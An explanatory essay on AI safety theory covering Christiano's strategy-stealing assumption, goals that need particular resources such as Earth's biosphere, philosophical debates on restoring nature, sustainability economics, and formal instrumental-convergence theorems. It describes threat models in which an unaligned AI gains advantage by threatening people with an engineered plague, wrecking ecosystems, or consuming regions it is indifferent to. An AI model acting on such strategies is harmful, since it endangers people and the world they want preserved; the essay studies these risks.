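# Final goals that require preserving particular resources, such as Earth's biosphere

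## How would an aligned AI copy an unaligned AI's strategy, and what could stop it?

Some goals require preserving one particular thing. A person who wants Earth's biosphere to survive (all living things on the planet, and the air, water, soil and climate they depend on) can't accept an equal mass of asteroid in its place. By contrast, someone who wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible can use almost any matter and energy, wherever it is. The difference matters in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because one hope about how people might keep their influence alongside dangerous AI works best for goals that don't depend on particular resources.

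An aligned AI tries to do what the people it serves want, while an unaligned AI pursues goals that people do not share. If the two compete, people might still do well, provided that their AI gathers resources as effectively as any rival and lets them decide later how to use those resources. But the rival may be free to consume something that people wanted to keep. A goal-specific asset is something, such as the biosphere, that some goals need intact and others can use up.

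### Why agents with different goals seek the same resources

An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help it achieve something else. Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain instrumental goals unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. It would still want space, time, free energy and matter, since more of these helps with almost any goal, and it would have no prior reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Nick Bostrom (2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and applied it even to goals tied to one place. He argued that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to harvest resources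 from the rest of the cosmos, if only to build better defences around that planet.

Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is among them, and David Thorstad argues that the existing theorems on power-seeking prove less than claimed. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents will tend to seek power, but argues that one often can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. The choice between keeping an old forest and replacing it with a mine may be such a case, since the mine makes many futures possible but permanently rules out one. Tarsney expects better predictions for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

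### The symmetry argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. Humans might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will eventually go to things they like. Suppose they divide into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. All 100 parties can then expect equal influence, so the human groups can expect 99% of the total.

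Christiano takes the symmetry step from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, which proves it for a simple model. Each of n players picks an action, and their shares of a prize depend on those actions and possibly on an unknown fact about the environment. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares.

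Suppose one coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, and a rival coalition contains the rest. The large coalition forms k − 1 groups of the rival's size, and any players left over do as they like. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the rival. The rules treat these groups and the rival identically, so they all have the same expected share of the prize, which is at most 1/k. With k = 100, that leaves an average of at least 99% for everyone else, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

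The guarantee applies only to majorities. Taylor also shows that in some symmetric games a majority can take nearly the whole prize, so a small coalition can't count on its proportional share. Christiano likewise concludes that a majority can steal a minority's strategy but not the reverse. The hope therefore depends on people and their aligned AI already holding most of the resources. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's post that he was a little confused about how the world would reach that point, since he worries about scenarios where people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AI anyway.

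"Stealing" a strategy is a game theory term for copying it. In the simplest case, the aligned AI runs the same business as the unaligned one and pays the profits into a different bank account. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, competing with a paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal. The two behave identically until the very end, when the utilitarian builds something valuable instead of paperclips.

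Real strategies are harder to copy than actions in a model. Taylor points out that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's location. To illustrate, a plan to dig in one place is useless to a group whose land is elsewhere. The majority has to copy a way of turning one's own situation into a plan, and it's not obvious how to infer that from another agent's behaviour. Christiano replied to a similar worry in the comments that the aligned AI need not watch its rival, because it can use whatever procedure the rival used to find its plan. He wrote that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do no worse than to look for a strategy that helps with a variety of long-term goals. That fallback is goal-neutral accumulation, which means gathering resources by the methods that work best whatever the final goal is.

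Christiano requires the influence humans gain to be "flexible", meaning that they can decide later what to do with it. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run. A paperclip maximizer already knows what it wants, so it could turn its steel into paperclips immediately. Humans who copied that step would match the AI's output but gain nothing. They need the steel, money or computers in a form that will still be useful once they have decided what they want.

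### Where ecosystems enter the argument

In Taylor's model, nobody can shrink the prize, and any two shares of the same size are equally good. Neither condition holds for a living planet, because an agent can destroy it, and a larger share of what remains doesn't compensate someone who wanted the planet. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden attributed one group of failures of the strategy-stealing assumption to real conflicts not being zero-sum, and another to humans caring about more than acquiring flexible long-term influence.

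Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The one he considers most important is that people might be able to build smart AI but not aligned AI. Two others involve goal-specific assets and could happen even if alignment goes well.

He calls one of them human fragility. An AI aligned with humans may have to keep them alive, partly because they like being alive and partly because they need time to work out what they want and tell the AI. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have to, so it could gain an advantage by threatening people with an artificial plague or by "trashing natural ecosystems that humans rely on". Christiano adds that the unaligned AI may also be at a disadvantage, since values held in machines depend on complex infrastructure, which may be more or less of a liability than an ecosystem. He thinks people could go into storage as a last resort and wake up later. Most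 would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be.

In that passage, ecosystems are life support that humans could in principle replace with something else. A person could be frozen while the forests outside die, then wake in a sealed habitat that supplies everything a body needs. But if that person's final goal was for the forests to go on living, surviving in storage would not achieve it. Christiano's example therefore covers only part of the problem, because making humans more resilient does not help people who want the ecosystem itself to survive.

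The other relevant failure, which Christiano calls "other preferences", arises because people care about things besides the long-term future. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources uses all of them to influence the future, while humans with the other 99% use a tenth of theirs. The humans then put in 9.9 units against the AI's 1, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, which Christiano rounds to 10%. He regards this as a one-time advantage, and thinks a majority might even recover it, for example by taxing savers.

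Scruples about how to acquire resources are a bigger problem for the strategy-stealing assumption. An agent that refuses to dig up a rainforest for the ore beneath it may fall further behind with each round of investment, and Christiano concedes that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. If the scruples are strong, he writes, they probably violate strategy-stealing "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". He doubts that the effect will be large, because he expects people's short-term preferences to be mostly compatible with defence and resource acquisition, though he says he isn't confident. That expectation is more plausible for a preference such as taking weekends off than for a preference to leave most of a planet's surface alone while all the factories are on that planet.

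Carlsmith's similar list includes moral constraints that a paperclip maximizer would ignore, and the "unique vulnerability" of values that require protecting frail biological humans. He concludes that the assumption may well be false in important ways. Christiano is more favourable to the assumption. He does not think it is strictly true, but considers it a good enough approximation to act on, and treats the possible failures as separate risks. He also notes that a large coalition has options besides copying, since a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. In a poll on the forum that hosts his post, 23 readers put the probability that the approximation is good enough at between 5% and 75%, with a median of 28%. These readers selected themselves, so the poll mostly shows how little they agreed.

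### Equal influence and a good outcome

Some of that disagreement may come from people judging different claims. Wei Dai, who argued with Christiano at length in the comments, noticed that people, including himself, switched between two meanings of "strategy-stealing assumption". The narrow meaning is that humans can capture about as much flexible influence as a similarly sized unaligned AI (the equal-influence claim). The broader meaning adds that the universe and human values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome (the good-outcome claim).

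Goal-specific assets can break either claim. In the earlier example of a rainforest with ore beneath it, a rival might be digging up forests of its own. If the aligned AI leaves its forest standing, it has less metal than the rival and must also guard something large and flammable that the rival doesn't need, so the equal-influence claim may fail. If the aligned AI digs, it keeps pace, and its users later hold their full share of the world's influence. But the forest they wanted to use that influence to preserve is gone, so equal influence hasn't led to a good outcome.

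Wei Dai suggested a similar case in another comment. An unaligned AI uses up resources that are useful for human goals to get resources that are useful for itself. The aligned AI copies this, and by the time humans figure out what their goals are, it is too late. Dai then withdrew the point because Christiano had described the arrangement as an interim one that people would replace, say within 1,000 years, before they gained access to most of the universe's resources. Nearly all of those resources would therefore still be there when people came to choose.

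The withdrawal was justified if people turn out to want a great deal of matter and energy, because whatever an AI uses in the first thousand years would be negligible by comparison. But it doesn't address the case where they turn out to want one particular planet in one particular state. Resource-gathering begins on Earth, so an unrestrained industry could consume the biosphere among the first things it uses, and nothing in the untouched galaxies could replace it.

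Christiano partly answers this by saying that an aligned AI should pursue the resources its user thinks valuable "without costs that the user would consider serious". Such an AI would not dig up the rainforest if its user objected. This protects the good-outcome claim, at least where the user knows enough to object, but the equal-influence claim then needs defending, because the AI follows a rule that its rival doesn't. How much this weakens the hope depends on how much the rule disadvantages the AI.

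### Absolute cost and competitive cost

That loss can be measured in two ways, which can give very different answers. The absolute loss from protecting an asset is the fraction of all resources ultimately within reach that the protector gives up. It includes the asset itself, which nobody can convert into something else, and any resources lost through delay. Bostrom notes that the accelerating expansion of the universe carries remote regions permanently out of reach. Christiano gives a reason to think that delay adds little to the absolute loss, which is that astronomical events take millions of millennia, while human decisions shift the start of space colonization by decades.

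A protector can lose a share of resources to a rival because it grew more slowly or had more to defend. A protector with no rival can take its time, but if a rival is already on its way to the same stars, a delay of a few decades can matter a great deal, even if it doesn't reduce the total resources. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that agents will prefer to acquire resources sooner, both to use them for longer and to gain a first-mover advantage in keeping others away from them. Bostrom observes that an agent that starts late may find that its competitors have secured everything accessible.

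## Which goals depend on particular things, and what would count as preserving them?

Nobody can work out what protection requires without knowing what has to survive. A sealed building might be enough if people need only air, water and food, but not if they want the Amazon rainforest to go on living.

### Four kinds of dependence

People depend on the biosphere for breathable air, clean water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that serves people needs them alive and free to think, because, as Christiano points out, "do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only while the human is there to consult.

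Other goals concern nature more directly. Some people value ecosystems and species for themselves, and would want coral reefs to survive even if nobody ever dived on one again. Others value a particular place, such as the valley where they grew up or a mountain they consider sacred, and no similar place could replace it for them.

Preserving a habitat is usually an instrumental goal, so anything that kept people equally healthy could replace the habitat. Likewise, an AI that is trying to learn people's values needs the people, and needs the forest only if they do. Staying alive is a final goal for nearly everyone, but it concerns people rather than their habitat. By contrast, a machine that performed a reef's functions would not satisfy someone whose final goal is the reef's survival.

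Some arguments for protecting nature don't distinguish between preserving nature itself and preserving the conditions it supplies. In *Earth Is the Training Distribution*, Félix Pharand-Deschênes argues that the biosphere is not one value to trade against others, because no preference would make sense without it. People and their institutions can hold values only while their physical surroundings stay fairly stable, so a system that trades away that stability defeats itself. This seems right about the present, but it gives no reason to keep the forests once machines can supply the same conditions without them.

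### Would a substitute do?

The least exotic substitute is a sealed shelter, which would meet the need for a habitat if it recycled its own air, water and food for generations. Such recycling is hard to sustain. In Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993, oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to about 14%, and the operators had to pump more in. An advanced AI could presumably do better.

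People in a shelter could still think and talk, so an AI could still learn from them. They might even be safer from manipulation. Christiano counts manipulation as a separate weakness, since a rival that can change what people want doesn't need to kill them. But he thinks people would find losing contact with other humans a great loss. A generation that grew up indoors might also care less about forests, and then it would be hard to tell whether the AI had learned human values or changed them.

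Storing people frozen, which Christiano considers a workable but unwelcome last resort, reduces the habitat they need to a cold room with a power supply. But frozen people can't reflect or tell an AI whether to flood a valley, so when they wake they can decide only about things that still exist.

An upload is a running copy of a mind, made by reproducing the workings of a brain in a computer. It would need electricity and hardware instead of air. Philosophers disagree about whether an upload would be the original person, or would be conscious at all, so someone who wants to survive may not accept one. An upload could more easily serve the goal of learning what people want, because it would only have to reach the conclusions the person would have reached, and be free to do so. That freedom is doubtful if somebody else controls the hardware and can edit or restart the upload.

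Rebuilding a destroyed ecosystem might satisfy some preservation goals but not others. Suppose an AI mines a forest and later replants it with the same species in the same pattern. Once the new forest is established, it can clean the air and shelter animals again, and it meets the goal of having forests of that kind. But it doesn't meet the goal of preserving the plants and animals that lived there, because they are dead. Any species that left neither living members nor a usable genetic record is also gone.

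A simulated ecosystem supplies only the experience of visiting one, not physical benefits such as breathable oxygen. Someone who cares only about animal welfare might accept a simulation detailed enough for the animals in it to feel, if that is possible, but that person's goal never depended on Earth's biosphere.

| Substitute | Keeping people alive | Learning what they want | Ecosystems for themselves | A particular place |
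|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed shelter | Yes, if it runs for generations | Mostly | No | No |
| Storage and revival | Yes, given a habitat on waking | Only after waking | No | No |
| Uploads | Disputed | Perhaps, if faithful and free | No | No |
| Rebuilt ecosystem | Yes, if people last until it works | Yes, on the same condition | In part | Disputed |
| Simulated ecosystem | No | No | Only if simulated life counts | No |

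Technology could therefore let humans survive without the biosphere, though the resources required would depend on how far industry has spread. For goals about nature itself, much depends on whether a good enough replacement counts as the original.

### Can an equal replace the original?

Robert Elliot's *Faking Nature* (1982) starts with a company that wants to mine beach sand for rutile, a titanium ore. The mine will destroy the dunes, but the company promises to rebuild them afterwards. Elliot uses the term "restoration thesis" for the idea that rebuilding the dunes would make up for the damage. He rejects the thesis even assuming that close inspection wouldn't reveal the dunes had been rebuilt.

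Elliot's reason is that an object's value can depend on its origin. Someone who is promised a Vermeer and receives a perfect replica can reasonably complain. Elliot thinks people value wild places partly because humans didn't make them, and a replanted dune lacks that history however skillfully it is restored.

Elliot tests the idea on John, who loves wilderness. In the first case, a captor wires John to a machine that gives him the experience of hiking through a forest. In the second, John walks through a real landscape of plastic trees, and in the third, through living forest that people have restored after strip-mining. Each time, he believes he is in untouched wilderness. Elliot thinks the living trees are far better than the plastic ones, which are slightly better than the machine, but that John always gets less than he wants because he wants the world to be a certain way and it isn't.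 By the same reasoning, an AI that mined a forest overnight and rebuilt it before anyone woke would have deprived John of something he wanted, even though he would never notice.

Elliot still accepts that a restored forest is worth having, that improving a barren landscape can be good, and that other considerations may outweigh the loss. He answers the objection that a fenced and guarded wilderness is already artificial by saying that what matters is an unbroken causal connection with the past, which a fence doesn't interrupt. On this view, an AI assigned to protect a forest could guard its borders without destroying the forest's value.

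In a review of *Faking Nature*, Peter Losin objected that restoration, unlike forgery, isn't a form of deception. A better comparison would be the restored ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, which few people regard as a fake. Andrew Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, also rejects the forgery analogy. He distinguishes malicious restoration, which serves as an excuse for doing damage, from benevolent restoration, which repairs damage already done. An AI that offered to replant a forest so that it could mine there first would be proposing malicious restoration.

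Losin's other objection is that people may value untouched places more even if those places aren't more valuable. This matters for deciding what is really good, but much less for an aligned AI, which is trying to do what John wants. If John wants a forest that nobody has ever mined, a restored one doesn't satisfy him, even if his reasons are poor. John might change his mind after hearing Losin's argument, but if an AI had already mined the forest, he could no longer choose to keep it unmined.

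Elliot's argument covers only natural things. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a broader "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. His two main grounds are that people can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, as someone might value a reef for itself, and that they can value it because of its special relation to them, as someone might value the valley where they grew up. He adds more briefly that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

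*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates Cohen's view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose the sculptor could grind up the statue and use its unique material to make an *Eve* that everyone agreed was better. On Cohen's view, the sculptor should leave *David* alone, because making the swap would treat the statue as a mere container for beauty. Cohen allows replacement when the gain is large enough, but holds that people should still regret what they lost.

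But then Pugh and his co-authors change the story. Michelangelo has enough material for both statues, but as soon as he finishes *Eve*, he thinks of a better statue that would require destroying it. Replacing *Eve* now seems much easier to accept, although it exists just as *David* does. They conclude that the reluctance to replace *David* comes mostly from a shared history with it, and very little from the fact that it exists. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, makes the related point that people who want to bring about as much value as possible can count historical significance as part of a thing's value, and then many of Cohen's examples no longer conflict with their view. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) likewise finds that Cohen's own examples don't favour his thesis over ordinary theories of value, but describes another case that does for people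 who share his attitude.

This dispute may not matter much for the biosphere. Life on Earth has a history of several billion years, so even a theory that protects only things with a long history would protect it. Such a theory would give less protection to a recently planted wood.

Ralf Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, points out that Cohen's bias can protect a replacement that should never have been made. Suppose an old forest has a value of 10 and its existence counts for another 3. A replacement must then be worth more than 13 to justify clearing it, so a garden worth 14 would qualify but one worth 12 would not. If somebody clears the forest anyway and plants the garden worth 12, that garden gets its own bonus of 3 because it now exists. It counts for 15, so people should not replace it with the garden worth 14, and Cohen's rule gives them no reason to correct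 the mistake. The rule would therefore benefit a rival that acted first and heard objections afterwards.

Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, similarly worries that Cohen's principle favours whatever exists now and so can't explain why people should restore what they have lost. He compares it with two alternatives. Samuel Scheffler ties the reason to preserve something to people's actually valuing it, and he thinks people can value only things they are acquainted with, so his view doesn't easily explain why people should preserve wilderness that nobody has visited. Nebel himself proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that people should preserve these things when survival is good for the things themselves. Bulldozing an ecosystem is bad for that ecosystem, and creating a new one doesn't make up for the loss, because (as many philosophers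 believe) coming into existence can't be better for a thing than never existing.

These theories would have an AI protect different things. One example is a deep-sea vent whose animals no human has ever seen. Cohen would protect it if it is valuable, and Nebel would if an ecosystem can fare well or badly. Scheffler's view has difficulty covering it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on the pain of losing things that have become part of one's life, so the vent would also be unprotected unless someone had grown attached to it.

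Another reply is that only the kind of thing matters. Nebel accepts this for pleasures, since nobody has reason to hold on to one pleasant sensation when a better one is available. It is also plausible for species, since a person who wants tigers to survive usually doesn't mean the tigers alive today, which will all be dead in a few decades. Such a goal still needs a continuing population, or at least the means to restart one. The philosopher Alastair Gunn argued that people could restore a damaged environment to its full value if its distinctive species still existed. Elliot (1994) answered that even if the species survived, a restored environment would lack the property of having evolved naturally. Gunn's view would allow an AI to clear a forest if it kept the species and rebuilt the habitat, while Elliot's would count the clearing as a permanent loss.

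Utilitarians go further and care only about the welfare a place supports. They have no special reason to keep the forest if the same land or energy could support happier lives. Elliot observes that utilitarians may still side with conservationists, but only when preferences or pleasures happen to favor conservation. An AI with abundant resources could probably arrange for them to favor something else. The forest is therefore not a goal-specific asset for utilitarians, and they lose nothing when an AI replaces it with something that supports more welfare.

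Even people who insist on the original rarely want it to stay exactly as it is. Nebel notes that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, since part of its point is that it disappears. An ecosystem consists of things being born, eating each other and dying, so an AI that froze a forest solid would destroy it even though its atoms remained. Preserving an ecosystem must therefore mean letting its processes continue without a break that its admirers would regard as its end. They will disagree about how much warming, or how many lost species, amounts to such a break.

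### Weak and strong sustainability

Economists argue about substitution too, but mostly in terms of quantities. They distinguish natural capital, meaning nature's productive stocks such as forests and fisheries, from made capital such as factories and roads. In *Weak versus strong sustainability*, Neumayer (2003) describes a dispute between supporters of weak sustainability, who believe made capital can substitute for natural capital in the long term, and supporters of strong sustainability, who believe it can't.

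Robert Solow stated the weak view clearly in his 1991 lecture *Sustainability*. He argued that resources can generally replace one another, just as people who can't eat one species of fish can eat another, so "we do not owe to the future any particular thing". In his view, the present generation owes the future a general capacity to live well.

Suppose a society has 100 units of wealth, W, and 100 units of nature, N, and is considering how much nature to turn into wealth. If the two are perfect substitutes, its welfare might be their average, (W + N)/2. One extra unit of wealth then makes up for each lost unit of nature, however little nature remains.

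Economists often use a more flexible formula. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) give its general form in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*. Its elasticity of substitution is higher when wealth replaces nature more easily. With an elasticity of 2 and equal weights, welfare is (½√W + ½√N)². Strong sustainability adds a minimum level of nature. Suppose welfare follows the same formula when N is at least 60 and drops to zero below that. The society needs the following amounts of wealth to keep its welfare at 100.

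| Nature remaining | Perfect substitutes | Imperfect substitutes | Imperfect substitutes, with a minimum of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 140 | 150 | 150 |
| 25 | 175 | 225 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 200 | 400 | No amount is enough |

With imperfect substitutes, each unit of nature takes more wealth to replace as nature gets scarcer. The first unit lost takes about one unit of wealth to replace, but when 25 units remain, the next takes three. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) proposes this as a requirement for any good measure of well-being, and criticises simple averages because they rank a country that scores 0.5 on two indicators level with one that scores 1 and 0. But only the minimum prevents wealth from making up for the loss of all nature. In the middle column, a society that quadruples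 its wealth can lose all its nature and be no worse off.

Official accounts mostly follow the weak view. Drupp and colleagues note that the World Bank's 2021 wealth accounts hold the value of a forest's services constant over time, even though that value changes as wealth grows and forests shrink. They estimate that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year, which would double it in roughly 41 years. For forests they find a slower rise of about 1.3% a year, and correcting for it raises the value of those forest services over a century by about 40%.

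Strong sustainability is concerned with the amount of nature, N, rather than with particular places. Its formula gives the same answer if an AI destroys one valley and protects an equally rich one next door. Supporters of strong sustainability generally accept such trades. Frank Figge explains in *Capital Substitutability* that they usually let a society use up oil if it builds up a renewable fuel that serves the same purpose. The ecological economist Herman Daly called the version that forbids all substitution "absurdly strong".

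Requiring that particular things be preserved may be absurd as a rule for everything, but it fairly describes what some people want for a few things. In a later lecture, Solow agreed that it makes sense to preserve certain unique things, such as Yosemite, for their own sake, but he added that nobody could treat the whole world this way. If someone cares about Yosemite, their goals must include a separate term for it, with its own minimum, and no number of other valleys will raise that term.

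### How much do people protect nature now?

If many people had goals like that, it might show in how they treat the planet. According to the UN-backed Protected Planet Report, protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of land and inland waters and 8.4% of the ocean in 2024. Governments agreed in 2022 to raise both figures to 30% by 2030.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimated in 2025 that people had cleared 10.9 million hectares of forest, about a quarter of one percent of the world's total, each year over the previous decade. This was down from 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s. New forest offset part of the loss, so the net decline was about 4.1 million hectares a year. The net figure matters to someone who wants a certain amount of forest, but Elliot's John should look at the total cleared, because he doesn't accept a new plantation as a replacement for an old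 forest.

Surveys lend some support to the view that people care about nature only a little. Drupp and colleagues gathered 735 estimates from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for ecosystem services. They found that when income rises by 1%, the amount people would pay rises by about 0.6%. If that relationship holds for larger changes, a person whose income doubles would offer about 50% more, which is a smaller share of their income. Under the standard formula, this implies an elasticity of substitution of about 1.7, which means that on average people treat nature as fairly easy to trade for other goods.

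The response to income varies around this average, from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to about 0.9 for spiritual and religious values. That means people are readier to accept other goods in place of a clean river than in place of a sacred one. This makes sense because a treatment plant can do much of what a wetland does, while a holy mountain has no obvious substitute.

However, these numbers can't show what people would accept for losing all ecosystem services. With an elasticity of 1.7 and equal weights, the formula implies that a society with about six times today's wealth would be content with none at all, which is wrong because people need air to breathe. The surveys ask about modest changes, such as a cleaner lake or a somewhat larger reserve, and a person can be flexible about those but refuse to give up the last forest at any price. If people require a minimum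 and the world is still above it, their choices today might look much like those of people who require no minimum.

The other reading is that people do care but fail to coordinate. Suppose a million people would each pay $3 to keep a forest, while its owner can earn $1 million by clearing it. Together they would pay $3 million, but each person can leave the paying to the others, nobody collects the money, and the owner clears the forest. An observer who saw only the result might wrongly infer that people valued the forest at less than $1 million in total.

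Governments exist partly to solve coordination problems, and the protected areas are evidence that they sometimes do. The protected areas are also evidence that coordination problems don't explain every failure to preserve nature, because most governments could protect far more of the forests they control. Coordination is a better explanation when several countries are involved, because much of the benefit of a standing rainforest goes to foreigners, through its effect on the climate and the species they are glad exist, while the country that leaves it standing gives up the farmland.

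Both readings are probably partly true. The record is strong evidence that most people don't regard every hectare as priceless, and a protector who assumed they did would give up a great deal to preserve things its users would gladly trade. It is much weaker evidence about the biosphere as a whole, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to sell that. The coordination problem could also persist after aligned AI arrives. If a million people each have an AI that faithfully serves its own user, each AI may spend its user's $3 on something else because $3 won't save the forest.

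## What does an optimizer do to a place it values, and to one it does not?

Much of today's wilderness survives because clearing it would cost more than it would earn. Advanced AI could lower that cost nearly everywhere. Whether a place survived would then depend on the AI's goals and on what else it could do with the materials there. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a small mathematical model of this decision. They wanted to test Omohundro's claim that agents with almost any goal will gather resources, and to answer people who expect a powerful AI to leave humanity alone. The agent in their model is an optimizer, meaning it always follows the plan that scores highest by its own goals.

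### Regions, resources and values

The model's universe has n regions, which could be valleys, planets or galaxies. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ, such as "forested" or "strip-mined", and the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

Many actions need resources. The agent divides a pool of them among the regions, and the share it sends to a region determines what it can do there. An action may use up those resources, return them or produce new ones, and whatever comes back goes into the pool for the next step. Resources include technologies as well as ore and energy, because a technology makes new actions possible. For example, the agent can be unable to act in a distant region until it has built a way to get there.

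Regions affect each other only through this pool, so metal from a valley can become a telescope on the Moon, but smoke from that valley can't drift into a neighboring valley.

When the agent stops, its utility function gives each region a score that depends on the region's final state, and adds up the scores:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same in every state, so a forest there scores the same as a heap of slag. It is also indifferent to anything that designers forget to include in U, which is a problem if people don't yet know what they want.

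Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a plan in one region where each step returns at least the resources that went into it and at least one step produces something new. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to build but later return it. Strictly, a panel qualifies only if building it and running it until it has returned that energy count as a single step. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it uses only resources that those plans leave idle.

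### Three theorems and a price

Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and the region offers a cheap lunch compatible with one of the agent's optimal plans. By Theorem 1, at least one optimal plan then extracts new resources from the region, because the agent can add the cheap lunch to the compatible plan without losing anything it values. But an equally good plan might leave the region alone, so the theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to avoid extracting those resources.

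Theorem 2 shows when an agent that is indifferent to region i has a motive to extract resources from it. Let u be the highest score the agent can reach across all the other regions without using resources from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere, b, which scores U(b). If U(b) > u, every optimal plan for this agent extracts resources from region i.

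Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the region's highest and lowest possible scores:

Δuᵢ = max Uᵢ − min Uᵢ

If U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, where Δuᵢ is the difference between region i's highest and lowest scores, every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region. An agent that takes nothing from it scores at most u elsewhere, plus the region's highest score. An agent that exploits it can get U(b) elsewhere, plus at least the region's lowest score. Exploiting the region is therefore better whenever the gain elsewhere, U(b) − u, exceeds Δuᵢ, even if that reduces the region to its lowest score.

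Suppose an AI gives a standing forest a score of 10 and a cleared one 0, and can score 100 in the rest of the universe without the ore under the forest. If the ore would raise that 100 to 108, the AI leaves the forest standing, because its total with the forest is 110. If the ore would raise it to 111, the AI clears the forest. In general, this AI clears the forest whenever the ore would add more than 10 to its score elsewhere.

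Δuᵢ is the largest gain the AI could need before it gives up protecting the region, and a smaller gain may be enough. If the AI can mine in a way that leaves a thinner forest with a score of 7, it loses only 3 points and will mine for any gain above that. But extraction need not do much damage, since collecting fallen branches also counts. The theorem therefore guarantees that the AI will use the region, but not that it will destroy it.

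All three theorems rely on the idea that extra resources can't hurt an agent, since it can always ignore them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that new options can't lower the best score an agent can expect if its old options remain available, require no more resources and keep their value. Mining a unique forest violates those conditions, because the agent can no longer choose to keep the forest. Theorem 3 allows for this by requiring the gain to exceed the most the agent could lose.

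Even Cohen would accept a replacement for something he values if the gain were large enough, so an AI's willingness to do the same doesn't make it misaligned. The AI goes wrong if it would accept a much smaller gain than its users would. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names two ways an AI could undervalue human control of the future, and both could apply to a forest. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives too little weight to the loss. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so much that achievable progress on it outweighs the loss. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown real systems will be so badly misaligned.

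Swamping is the harder problem for a goal about one place, because the place stays the same size while the AI's opportunities elsewhere grow. Suppose the AI values the forest at 60 and each star system it settles at 1. If the ore lets it settle 61 more systems, it clears the forest. Designers could prevent this by capping the total value of everything else at, say, 50. The cap would protect the forest completely, but the AI would undervalue other things its users might want in large amounts.

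### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. Each region has a weight, and each 1 adds its region's weight to the agent's score.

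Suppose region h has a weight of 2 and contains a single bit, set to 1, while region b has a weight of 5 and contains a single bit, set to 0. The agent's score starts at 2. If it burns the bit in h, it can use the energy to set the bit in b to 1, which raises its score to 5. If b had a weight of 1, the same trade would lower the score from 2 to 1, so the agent wouldn't make it. If the agent has nothing else to burn, it burns h's bit whenever b has the higher weight.

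Now add region c, which has a weight of 3 and also contains a single 0. That bit adds nothing to the score as it stands, since only 1s count. The agent has several options:

| Plan | h (weight 2) | b (weight 5) | c (weight 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Burn h's bit to set c's | X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Burn h's bit to set b's | X | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Burn b's bit to set c's | 1 | X | 1 | 5 |
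| Burn c's bit to set b's | 1 | 1 | X | 7 |

The agent burns c's bit and spares h's, even though it gives c more weight. The bit in h is already worth 2, while the bit in c would be worth something only if the agent spent energy on it. A place that an optimizer values modestly can therefore survive if the optimizer has something worthless to use instead.

The worthless bit in c protects h only while the agent has no better use for a second unit of energy. If we add a region d, with a weight of 4 and a single 0, the agent still burns c's bit to set b's, but it also burns h's bit to set d's, because that raises its score from 7 to 9.

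If the agent gives region h a weight of zero, it treats all of h as fuel. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan burns all of h's bits, or all but one, if each region has m bits, the agent gives every other region a positive weight, and those other regions contain at least m zeros in total.

### Are resources elsewhere plentiful enough?

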